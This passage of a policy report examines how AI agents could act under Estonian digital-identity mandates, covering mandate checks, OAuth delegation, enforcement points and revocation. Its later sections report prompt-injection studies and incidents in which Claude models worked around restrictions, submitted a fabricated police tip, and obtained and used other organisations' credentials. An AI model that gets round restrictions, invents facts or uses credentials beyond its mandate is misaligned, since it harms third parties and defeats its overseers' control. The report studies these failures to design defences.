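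If parliament passes the bill soon, people may have agent codes long before most services have a common way to check them. Michal and Vahtras want to move quickly, while RIA was still preparing to consult the market in October 2026 and has until spring 2028 to finish. Until services have a common check, the safest course would be to refuse the codes or accept them only for reading data. It would be riskier for each service to invent its own login for agents, since an attacker could then look for the weakest one.

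RIA gives a different reason for not waiting too long, warning that without common Estonian rules, public services could come to depend on foreign proprietary solutions or split into systems that don't work together. Estonia already had this kind of split with mandates for people before it created Pääsuke.

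## How can a mandate state exactly what an agent may do?

An agent code would show the tax board whose software it is dealing with, but the mandate determines what that software may do. A computer has to be able to check the mandate without Mari explaining what she meant. Amounts and dates are easy to write in a checkable form. Purposes and open-ended tasks are much harder, and a few acts, such as voting, probably don't belong in a mandate.

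### The rule

A request from an agent consists of an action *x* on some data *d* at a time *t*, often with an amount *m*. Given a mandate *M*, the service should carry out the request only if all of these hold:

1. *M* is authentic, meaning that Mari granted it and nobody has altered it since.
2. The agent making the request has proved that it is the one *M* names.
3. *M* covers *x*, *d* and *m*.
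4. *t*_start ≤ *t* ≤ *t*_end.
5. *S* + *m* ≤ *L*, where *S* is the total the agent has already spent under *M* and *L* is the limit on that total.
6. Nobody has revoked *M*.

If a check fails, or the service can't perform it, the service refuses.

As with any key-bound mandate, the service has to look up whether Mari has revoked it. Check 5 adds a second lookup, because a signed document can't contain a running total of what the agent has spent since she signed it. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) defines a similar check. Its inputs include the chain of grants that leads to the acting agent and how recent the revocation data are.

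The rule identifies the agent but not whoever is instructing it. If Mari's flatmate can type into her agent's chat window, his requests pass all six checks as long as they stay within her limits. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that also authenticates the human sender of each message.

### Mari's mandate as a record

Mari's wishes fit into a short record. The dates assume that she files her 2026 return in spring 2027.

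```
grantor    Mari's personal code
agent      Mari's agent code, public key K
valid      1 March 2027 to 30 April 2027
helpers    none

grant 1    tax board: read Mari's tax data
grant 2    tax board: submit Mari's income tax return for 2026,
           refund account left as it is
grant 3    Mari's bank: pay the tax board, at most €300 in total

signed     Mari
```

The mandate has no line forbidding changes to the refund account. Services refuse any action that the grants don't cover, so a ban would be redundant, and a list of bans would always miss something. But grant 2 still needs its condition about the account, because if the return form has a field for the account number, an agent could change the account while submitting the return.

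Suppose the agent makes three requests in April.

| Request | Who checks it | What the check finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April: pay €250 in tax | Bank | 0 + 250 ≤ 300 | Allow |
| 12 April: pay another €100 | Bank | 250 + 100 > 300 | Refuse |
| 13 April: change the refund account | Tax board | No grant covers this action | Refuse |

A limit on each payment would have allowed both payments. Mari's original wish that the agent may pay "up to €300" could mean per payment or in total, so the record has to include the words "in total".

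Keeping a total is harder when requests arrive together. If the agent sends two payments of €250 at the same moment and the bank reads the total for both before updating it, both payments pass. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves the amount before authorising a payment, in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The paper also deals with payments that time out. The bank may have paid the €250 even if its confirmation never arrived, so the system has to find out what happened before anyone tries again. It makes sense to keep the €250 reserved until then.

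The record also makes one institution responsible for tracking the total spent. If the bank and the tax board could both take payments under the mandate and each kept its own total, the agent could spend €600.

### Why each step may only narrow the authority

Mari's record allows no helpers, but agents often split up their work. An agent might start a second agent that only reads documents, and pass on part of its authority. Pääsuke already has the right rule for this. An accounting firm that passes a client's mandate to an employee may narrow the mandate but may not expand it. Without such a rule, an agent that can't change Mari's refund account could create a helper that can.

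Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, a proposal for signed mandates for AI agents, writes the rule out formally. A sub-mandate *M′* is valid under *M* only if:

- its grants are among those of *M* (Σ′ ⊆ Σ);
- its period lies within that of *M* (*V′* ⊆ *V*);
- it keeps every condition of *M* and perhaps adds some (Γ′ ⊇ Γ);
- any action that needs a person's confirmation under *M* still needs it under *M′*.

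If every link in a chain satisfies this, the last agent can do nothing that Mari didn't allow the first one to do. The service has to check every link, because a single link that grants too much would break the guarantee.

These checks can add little overhead. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) uses tokens to which each agent can add a block that tightens the limits. Each step adds 340 to 380 bytes, and in a deployment over the web the scheme added 0.22 milliseconds compared with no authentication. It rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's own tests.

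But narrowing does not protect a shared budget. Suppose €50 of Mari's €300 is left and the agent lets each of two helpers pay up to €50. Neither helper has more authority than the agent had, yet together they can spend €100. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes this point and adds that narrowing a token offline can't determine which helper may use the remainder. Prakash's tokens can carry a budget, but it limits each token separately, so the surrounding system has to track the total.

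### Tokens that name both parties

Existing web standards cover much of Mari's record. The most widely used framework is OAuth, which lets a program use someone's account at another service without getting the password, as when a calendar app reads flight bookings from an airline. An authorisation server asks the user for consent and issues an access token, which the program presents to the service that holds the data.

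Token exchange, the OAuth extension that distinguishes delegation from impersonation, can identify both a person and their agent in one token. The agent's software sends the authorisation server one token for Mari and another for the agent. It gets back a token with Mari as the subject and the agent as the "actor". If the software leaves out the agent's token, the result can only be impersonation. Mari's token may also name in advance who is allowed to act for her.

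The scope in such a token is a list of words, and each service decides what they mean. This works for grant 1 but is awkward for a €300 limit. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, treats a request for several scopes at several services as a request for every scope at every service. A token for reading and paying, valid at both the tax board and the bank, could therefore let the agent read Mari's bank account, which she never allowed.

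A token can also list the agents through which a task has passed. Services must ignore the earlier agents when deciding on access, so the authorisation server has to narrow the permissions when it issues each new token. McGuinness (2026) notes in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that OAuth still lacks a consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of tokens, or to classify the actor. The tax board might therefore learn that Mari has a representative but not that the representative is software.

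### Structured permission requests

Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth standard, replaces the list of words with structured objects. Each object has a type and can have fields for actions, locations and kinds of data, along with fields that the service defines. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, gives the example of permission to transfer €45 to a particular merchant. Another example, very close to grant 1, gives a third party 30 days of access to read a citizen's tax declaration for 2018.

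The standard requires the authorisation server to refuse an object with an unknown type or field, so a misspelled limit in a mandate produces an error rather than an unlimited permission. The server must also make the approved details available to the receiving service, which needs them to enforce the limits.

A single object still permits every combination of the values it lists. If one object listed the actions "read" and "submit" along with Mari's returns for 2025 and 2026, the agent could submit a new return for 2025. Separate objects avoid this, so Mari's record has separate grants for reading and submitting.

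Comparing two permissions is a bigger problem. Permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another, so Lodderstedt and colleagues offer no general method for deciding which of two requests is broader. But narrowing a permission requires this comparison. Racioppi makes it easier by allowing only simple constraints, such as exact values, fixed lists, number ranges, and whether a field is present. A computer can compare these easily, but they can't express subtle conditions.

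### A delegation token signed by the user

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, adapt the same web standards to AI agents. The user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there and then issues a delegation token. The service relies on three tokens:

- the user's ID token, which is the same as in an ordinary login;
- an agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and may describe its capabilities and limitations;
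- the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can contain the scope, an expiry date and an address for checking revocation.

The user signs the delegation token, so the service has evidence from Mari herself and not just from the identity provider. Estonia would have rough counterparts to all three in the TARA login, an entry in the planned register of agent codes, and a mandate. The main addition would be Mari's signature on the mandate, in a form a service can check directly.

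### Two systems built around mandates

Mandato and the Authority Protocol, the system in *Provable Authority*, combine the mandate with the machinery that checks each request.

In Mandato, a mandate has the same parts as Mari's record, including the grantor's signature. Each grant specifies a tool the agent may use, constraints on its use, an optional quota and one of three levels of oversight: automatic, confirm or forbid. A program between the agent and the services then permits each request, passes it to a person or denies it. No AI model takes part in this decision. If Mari set changes of refund account to "confirm", the request of 13 April would reach her with the mandate clause that required her confirmation.

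Racioppi modelled the mandate on the Italian civil-law contract of the same name so that lawyers would recognise it, but concedes that courts have not settled whether such a record counts as a legal act of delegation. The system is still being built and has no test results, though its specification lists more than 170 requirements and 22 use cases. Racioppi sets targets for later tests, such as that the check should add no more than 5% to a tool's typical running time in 95% of cases.

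The Authority Protocol comes from ChainIT, a company with its own identity and payment products, and is mainly about company payments. A person with authority in the company can grant an agent a narrower authority, with permitted payees, limits per payment and in total, and an end date. When the agent proposes a payment, the protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The system writes the payer, payee, amount and other details in a standard form and computes a hash of them.
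2. It checks the mandate and reserves the amount.
3. If the payment goes beyond what the agent may do alone, for instance because the payee is new or the destination has changed, a person has to approve that exact payment.
4. The system issues a credential that works once and only for this hash.
5. The payment service computes the hash again from the instruction it received, and pays only if the two match.

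The last step protects against someone changing the account number after the approval. The approval in step 3 covers a single payment and doesn't change the agent's mandate, so Mari could allow the extra €100 without permanently raising her limit.

*Provable Authority*, written by five ChainIT executives, describes an architecture and has no section on testing. It says the company's payment platform is "intended" to enforce the credentials. Neither system has therefore been shown to work under attack or in daily use. For now they are most useful as sources of design ideas. A state designing its own mandates could copy the reservation of amounts and the three levels of oversight without adopting either product.

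### What is hard to write down

#### Purposes

Mari surely wants her agent to act in her interest, but no program can reliably check a tax return against that phrase. A record can still contain it, and Mandato has a purpose field, which goes into the log for later analysis.

An agent could misread an invoice, file a return that costs Mari €2,000 in extra tax, and still comply with her mandate, because the €300 limit applies to payments, not to debts that a return creates. She could add a condition requiring the tax board to refuse any return that leaves her owing more than €300. This would catch the misread invoice but not a forgotten deduction that shrinks her refund. Racioppi accepts this limitation, writing that constraints bound "authority, not judgment".

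#### Open-ended tasks

An agent given a goal such as "sort out my taxes" may discover only halfway through that it needs a statement from a pension fund. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* treats this as a basic difficulty, because the agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants authority. Mari can either grant broad access in advance or let the agent ask her each time it needs something new. MiniScope, a research system, selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. This avoids granting permissions that the plan doesn't use, but it also gives the agent some influence over its own authority, since a more ambitious plan leads to more permissions.

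Information the agent finds while working may guide its decisions but must not widen its authority. For example, the agent can learn from a letter in Mari's inbox how much tax she owes, but the letter should not be able to add a payee, however official it looks.

#### What happens to the data afterwards

Permission to read Mari's tax data doesn't specify who else may receive the data. If her agent uses an AI model on a company's servers, that company receives the data. The same survey treats sending data to an outside service as a separate disclosure that needs its own permission. Mari's record contains no such permission, so strictly speaking her agent would have to run its model on her own computer. The tax board can't enforce this because it doesn't see what the agent does with the data afterward.

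#### Names that differ between services

A bank or the Portuguese tax office would not recognise the 191 permissions that Ilves counted for Estonian tax and customs reporting. Rich Authorization Requests gives services a common format for describing permissions, but no common set of permission types. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, a draft extension, would let programs look up a service's permission types, so that developers don't have to arrange them in advance. An agent could then find out which fields the Portuguese office expects, but someone would still have to decide whether "submit" there also covers a change of refund account. Glover, in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, lists authority that can travel between organisations as still missing.

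Even at one service, the meaning of a permission can change. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested 90 small edits to a data-sharing agreement. Six only reclassified a data field, without changing the policy's wording. All six changed what the system allowed, and an automatic check for risky policy changes passed them all. Pääsuke could have a similar problem because each service defines its own roles. If the tax board added the refund account to the role for submitting returns, every existing mandate with that role would cover the account too, without the grantor doing anything. It would be safer to apply such changes only to new mandates, or to ask existing grantors first.

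#### People who approve everything

Most people won't write structured records themselves. South and colleagues suggest that users describe the agent's limits in ordinary language, that an AI model translate the description into structured rules, and that the users check the result. The researchers consider ordinary language too imprecise to serve as the limit itself and leave testing the translation to future work.

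Lee and Lee sensibly add that an agent may draft the rules that bind it but must have no way to put them into force. This restriction doesn't help if Mari approves the draft without reading it. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", where users grant permissions without a proper review, but they don't measure it. Racioppi plans to record how long people take to confirm a request and how often they abandon it.

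Until there is better data, services should probably ask for approval rarely and show the specific details when they do. Mari is more likely to notice a problem if she sees the old and new account numbers than if the service asks whether the agent may "update her details".

### Where to enforce the limits

The same limit can sit in the agent's instructions, in a gateway that the agent's requests pass through, or at the receiving service.

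| Place | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Can express almost anything | The agent may misread or ignore them |
| A gateway | Can cover many services at once | Protects only what passes through it |
| The receiving service | Checks every request it carries out | Sees only its own part of the task |

Instructions alone are too weak for anything important. Lee and Lee gave a model access to records with protected fields. When only an instruction in the prompt protected those fields, they reached the model in all 105 cases, as expected, because a model has to receive data before it can follow an instruction about them. When a check on the tool calls enforced the rule, the fields reached the model in none of the 105 cases. However, sensitive values outside the named fields still got through in all seven cases.

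Lee and Lee also cite a fairer comparison, from an experiment on tool use. Agents made unauthorised tool calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5% when only the prompt restricted them, and 4% to 37% when the prompt listed the permitted tools. The rate fell to zero when a gateway hid all but the permitted tools.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, which works much like a gateway. The software that runs the agent must check each tool call against a signed record of permissions before executing it. Uchibeke, whose company APort develops the system, offered a $5,000 prize to people who could talk an AI agent into breaking the rules. Participants succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds.

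These figures show that a deterministic check can stop attacks that succeed against the model itself. However, *APort Vault* (2026), a follow-up with 14 models, notes that all 879 attempts came from one level of the contest. A policy that refuses everything would also stop every attack, so the zero doesn't measure how much useful work the agent could still do. To handle Mari's second payment, the system would also need something else to keep the daily total. The sample record in Uchibeke's paper contains a daily cap, but the published algorithm compares each request with fixed limits and uses no outside data.

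A gateway must also be the agent's only route to a service. Racioppi's design has the services accept connections only from the gateway, which a company can arrange for its own systems. Mari can't demand this of the tax board, and an agent on her laptop could bypass the gateway through an open browser session. The gateway must also be able to determine what each request does, since a click on "save" may or may not change the refund account.

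Still, a gateway could be useful before Estonian services recognise agents. It could hold Mari's login session, carry out the requests that fit her mandate and refuse the others, so the agent would never get her credentials. The tax board would see only Mari, so this would be impersonation, but the gateway would limit what the agent could do in her name, which a borrowed login doesn't.

In the long run, the receiving service is the best place to enforce most of Mari's limits. The tax board knows what its own forms do, and nobody can change her refund account without going through it. Its check works the same way whoever built the agent and wherever the agent runs. But every service has to build its own check, and services can't prevent harm that occurs elsewhere, such as an agent passing on tax data it was allowed to read. A gateway is better placed to stop that, so it makes sense to use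 both and leave the final decision to the service.

### Acts that need the person

Some acts should require a person's involvement, however carefully the mandate is written. RIA plans to use its Aruait pilot to establish where a service needs a person to step in, approve or sign.

Under EU law, an agent can't be a signatory, whatever its mandate says. The human's part in signing can be quite small, though. In an example by Lodderstedt and colleagues, the user approves a list of documents, each with its hash, and the resulting token permits signatures on those documents only. If the agent later swapped one contract for another, the hash would no longer match.

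The case for requiring people to act themselves is stronger for voting, because a vote is meant to record what the voter decided. Some countries, including the United Kingdom, let voters appoint a proxy, but the proxy has to be another person. Secrecy is another obstacle, because an agent voting on Mari's behalf would have access to her choice, and the company running the agent might too. Estonian voters can replace an online vote by voting again, so an agent with Mari's keys could overwrite a vote she had cast herself.

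Consent to medical treatment is similar. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine requires the free and informed consent of the person concerned, with special rules for people who are unable to give it. In England and Wales, adults can choose in advance who will make decisions about their treatment if they lose the capacity to make them. The law requires the chosen decision-maker to be an individual, although it lets a trust company look after their property. An agent could explain a leaflet to Mari or book her appointment, but it can't give informed consent for her.

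A tax return is different because the state mainly wants correct figures, and Estonians already let accountants file for them. Changing a refund account falls in between. A representative may be able to do it, but a mistake is expensive and hard to reverse, so it seems reasonable to ask Mari each time.

Services should refuse to let an agent perform any act that the law reserves to the person, even if its mandate lists that act. This adds a seventh condition to the rule, that *x* is not in the set *R* of reserved acts. The state should maintain *R*, because people who approve whatever an agent asks would also approve an exception to it. But the list protects only against agents that identify themselves.

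## How well do the limits hold when the agent errs, is deceived or oversteps?

Even if the tax board and the bank enforce Mari's mandate exactly as she signed it, her agent can still fail in three ways. It may misunderstand the task. It may follow instructions that someone has planted in an email or web page, which is called prompt injection. Or it may understand the task but find a way around a restriction it runs into.

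### What a scope check stops

| Failure | The check stops | The check lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Paying €2,500 when the bill is €250 | A return with a deduction that Mari may not claim |
| Planted instructions | Sending her refund to a stranger's account | Passing her tax data to whoever planted them |
| Working around a restriction | Repeating a refused payment under the agent code | Changing the refund account through Mari's own open session |

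No grant in the mandate covers the refund account, so the tax board refuses to change it whether the agent misread a letter or a fraudster wrote the letter. The mandate doesn't stop the false deduction, because Mari allowed the agent to submit the return. The tax board may still catch it by comparing the return with other records, but it would do the same with a return Mari had filled in herself.

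A simple bound shows how much the mandate contributes. Let *p* be the probability that the agent goes wrong during a task, *A* everything it could do under the mandate, and *H*(*a*) the harm from a course of action *a*. If every request passes through the check, then

expected harm ≤ *p* × max { *H*(*a*) : *a* in *A* }.

Better models lower *p*, and a narrower mandate lowers the maximum. Mari can partly work out the maximum in advance. For payments it is €300, payable only to the tax board. There is no such figure for the return, and she can't take back leaked tax data.

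The mandate limits the damage an agent can do only if every request passes through the check. When an agent misunderstands its task or follows planted instructions, its requests usually still pass through the check, so any damage stays within the mandate. An agent that works around restrictions may bypass the check.

### How often agents follow planted instructions

A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. Mari's agent has to read her invoices and emails, so anyone who emails her could include text that the agent mistakes for her instructions.

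*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

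These are success rates per attempt by determined attackers, so they don't measure how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary use. But an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 0.5%, that reaches 63% after 200 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because an email that deceives one copy of an agent will probably deceive many others. If much of Estonia used the same agent at tax time, a single well-made email could affect thousands of returns.

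Tests on agents that operate a web browser come closer to Mari's situation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran 123 test cases for *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025). Attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November 2025 the company reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a different test, and still called that a meaningful risk.

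Low attack success rates deserve some suspicion when the attacks were fixed in advance, because a real attacker, such as a fraudster seeking tax refunds, would adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

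None of these experiments used an Estonian login, an EU wallet or Aadhaar. They help to estimate *p* but are of little use for estimating the harm, because an agent in a test may make a payment that a real bank would have refused under the mandate.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Evidence about overstepping is more recent, and some of it involves real government websites. On 9 October 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour:

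- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using URL shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It withheld most of the organisations' names, partly at their request, and considers the real-world impact minimal.

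Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases came from a review of transcripts that began in July. Anthropic first searched cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off, then added runs in which it had deliberately given the model access for realistic tasks. The affected systems included a university's server and a state agency's database, which Claude queried without paying the agency's fee.

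Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

The cases show weaknesses in different parts of Mari's protection. The agent that should have stopped before submitting a form shows why the instruction "prepare the return but don't send it" is a weak safeguard. If the mandate lacks permission to submit, the tax board refuses the return whatever the agent does. A gateway that checks only the displayed address can miss where a shortened URL leads. The software flaw and the unpaid database query show that a receiving service's own checks can fail, and even a perfect mandate would not help if the tax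 board's website had a similar flaw.

The report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so it doesn't provide a value for *p*. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring found circumvention of restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's safety documentation. A completion is a single response, and a long task can take hundreds, so the risk per task can be much higher than the risk per completion. At exactly 0.01% and 200 independent completions per task, about 2% of tasks would include a circumvention. The true figure could be much lower, and many circumventions would be harmless.

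### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The best-documented case in the report began on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask the public for information about open homicide cases. The model filled in and submitted the tip form for a real killing.

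Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the web page. The page did not describe the perpetrator. Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and any destructive submission, but did not forbid sending forms in general.

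Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The company told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip until then because the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, though it was in the website's records. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

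This was closer to a misunderstanding than a workaround, because no restriction blocked the model. It produced what an example task on that page might look like, without regard for the real investigation behind it. The case also illustrates why a mandate should list permitted actions rather than prohibited ones. Anthropic's instructions contained five sensible prohibitions, but none covered the harmful action. A mandate that allowed only reading would have excluded the tip.

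But the police had no mandate to check. A tip form has to be open to the public, and an agent code would not have stopped a submission that required no identity. The tax board is in a better position because nobody can file Mari's return without logging in. Still, an agent that makes up a memory to complete a tip form could make up a business expense to complete a tax return, and the scope check would let it through.

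Neither side noticed the tip for over two months, even though the company that ran the agent kept complete transcripts. Mari would have no team to search her agent's transcripts. If it filed a false return in April, she might first learn of it from the tax board's questions in the autumn. The tax board could shorten this delay at little expense by sending her a notice after each submission, to an address the agent can't access.

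### When agents obtain other people's credentials

More serious incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Fortune (2026) reported that in one case a model's software package ended up on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. It also reported that the model obtained and used that company's credentials. None of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

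The first search for these cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

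One run in five would be far too high an estimate for an agent that fills in tax forms, because the testers had asked these models to break into something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has instructed the model to attack. However, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. The October cases are also harder to dismiss, because some of them came from ordinary web tasks. For national identity, the incidents mainly show what a capable agent can do with credentials it comes across, not how often it would use them.

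Anthropic has responded by changing its training and adding automatic monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. According to Rijo, the new tools blocked every case in the October report. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about these cases. When Anthropic tested a different classifier for its coding agent in March 2026, it missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. Such monitoring lowers *p*, but the tax board can't rely on it because the board doesn't control which agent Mari uses.

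### Asking a person first

The most common remedy is to have the user approve risky steps. This works only if the user reads the request and can recognise the mistake. Mari can recognise a wrong account number but is less likely to notice a false deduction, especially if the request shows only the final refund.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. This fits the idea of approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. A better test would mix harmful requests with harmless ones and count how many people refuse the harmful ones.

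Research on browser warnings suggests that people do heed some of them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored about 70% of Chrome's warnings about website certificates, which were often false alarms, but only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing. People might therefore keep heeding an agent's approval requests if these are rare and usually point to a real problem. Nobody seems to have measured this for agents that use a national identity, where a request may appear on the same phone screen as a dozen routine logins.

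The tax board should also write the request itself, based on the return it has received, and show it to Mari outside the agent's chat window. A summary written by a deceived agent could look normal, since a successful attack in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied left no trace in the agent's reply.

The tax board should also wait for Mari's approval itself, because an agent that is told to ask first may go ahead anyway, as happened on the government website in Anthropic's report. If the board holds the return as a draft until Mari signs it with a key that the agent can't use, the agent can't file it without her. The agent can still work overnight, and Mari can read and sign the return in the morning.

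### Separating reading from acting

Another remedy keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built such a system, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. For Mari it would work roughly like this:

1. One model sees only her request and writes a plan, such as "find the tax bill, read the amount, pay the tax board".
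2. A second model reads the bill and extracts the amount. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the bill can't make it do anything.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each value came from and refuses to use a value in ways that the rules don't allow.

With this protection, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark of simulated email, banking and travel accounts, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That drop seems small enough to accept for filing taxes, but the benchmark had no tax forms, and real paperwork may more often require the agent to change its plan after reading something.

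The separation protects the agent's plan but doesn't ensure that the data is accurate. A letter can't add a new payee, but a forged bill can still change the amount, up to Mari's €300 limit, and a forged receipt can still produce a false deduction. The separation also doesn't help if the agent misunderstands Mari's request.

A receiving service can't detect whether an agent is built this way, but it can support a cruder version by making reading and submitting separate permissions, as RIA intends to do in its Aruait project. Mari could then let one agent sort her inbox and another submit the return. The second agent would still depend on figures from the first, so she would have to check them.

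### Keeping the keys out of reach

An agent can't leak a key it never receives. *Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, apparently to get its work done. A gateway that holds the credentials and adds them to approved requests would prevent this, and so would keeping the key in secure hardware.

Neither fully protects Mari if she is already logged in. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking a coding agent to find out why a scrollbar had appeared on a page. He left his computer and returned to find the agent opening windows in his regular Firefox browser and then in Safari. He had not told it to use browser automation and had not thought it could. This is only one person's experience, and the agent did no harm, but the incident happened during routine work and without any attacker.

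If Mari's browser had an open session at the tax board, an agent like that could change her refund account without using her keys, and the change would appear to come from her. She can reduce the risk by running the agent under a separate user account or on another computer, where it can't reach her browser, but most people probably won't bother.

The tax board could also require a fresh signature for every change of refund account, even when the person logged in appears to be Mari. An agent that had only her open session could not change the account, whether or not it had identified itself as an agent. Signing would take Mari a few seconds on the rare occasions when she changes her bank, and it would also protect her against human thieves.

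## How fast can an agent's authority be withdrawn?

Suppose Mari notices that her agent is preparing a tax return full of invented expenses, and she wants to stop it immediately. How long this takes depends on what she revokes and how soon the tax board finds out. If the board checks her mandate before every action, it takes seconds. Under the EU's rules for attestations, it can take more than a day. Aadhaar has no way to stop one particular agent.

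### Four things Mari could end

If Estonia has introduced the agent code and Mari's agent logs in with its own key, she can revoke her own credential, the agent's key or the mandate, or close an open session, but ending one of these often leaves another working.

| What Mari ends | What stops | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Her own credential | Logins and signatures with it, by her or anyone else | The agent's key and its mandate |
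| The agent's key | New logins with that key | Other keys under the same agent code, and helpers with their own keys |
| The mandate | New actions that depend on it | The agent's other mandates, and any login it has borrowed from Mari |
| A session or token | Whatever was using it | A new login by the agent |

Blocking the card first, as many people would, is a mistake here because it stops Mari from using the card but doesn't stop the agent. Under the consolidated text of eIDAS on EUR-Lex, a qualified signature is valid only if the certificate was valid at the time of signing. If Mari signed the mandate in March and revokes her certificates in April, her signature on the mandate is still valid, provided that the tax board can tell when she signed.

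The opposite mistake is to withdraw the mandate of an agent that is using Mari's own login. This has no effect, because the tax board never checked for a mandate in that session.

Tokens cause a similar problem because they are meant partly to save services from repeating checks. If a service accepts a token for an hour without looking anything up, the agent can keep using it for up to an hour after Mari withdraws the mandate.

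A citizen who no longer needs an agent only has to end its mandate. If the agent is misbehaving or someone has stolen its key, she should also end its sessions and revoke the key. She needs to revoke her own credential only if the agent could use it. Few people will work this out in a hurry, so the state portal should offer one button that cancels an agent's mandates, keys and sessions without affecting the citizen's login.

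### How a service finds out

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list. The issuer signs a list of the certificates it has revoked and publishes a new version at intervals. Services download the list and rely on it until the next one is due. EuroCert's *What should you do to revoke or suspend a certificate?* describes how a Polish provider revokes a certificate within 24 hours of the request and adds it to such a list.

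A service can also ask the issuer whether a particular certificate has been revoked when it needs to rely on it. The answer is up to date, but the issuer has to be reachable and learns which service is dealing with whom.

Status lists avoid that disclosure. They work as follows:

1. The issuer gives each attestation a position *i* in a long string of bits, and writes *i* and the string's web address into the attestation.
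2. It signs and publishes the string. Bit *i* is 1 if the attestation is revoked and 0 if not.
3. The service downloads the whole string and looks at bit *i*.

At one bit each, a million attestations need only 125 kilobytes before compression. The issuer sees that someone downloaded the list but not which bit they wanted. IETF's *Token Status List* (2024), an early draft of the standard, calls this "herd privacy". EU rules require lists for wallets to cover at least 10,000 attestations where possible. The latest draft, *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), was awaiting publication as a standard in November.

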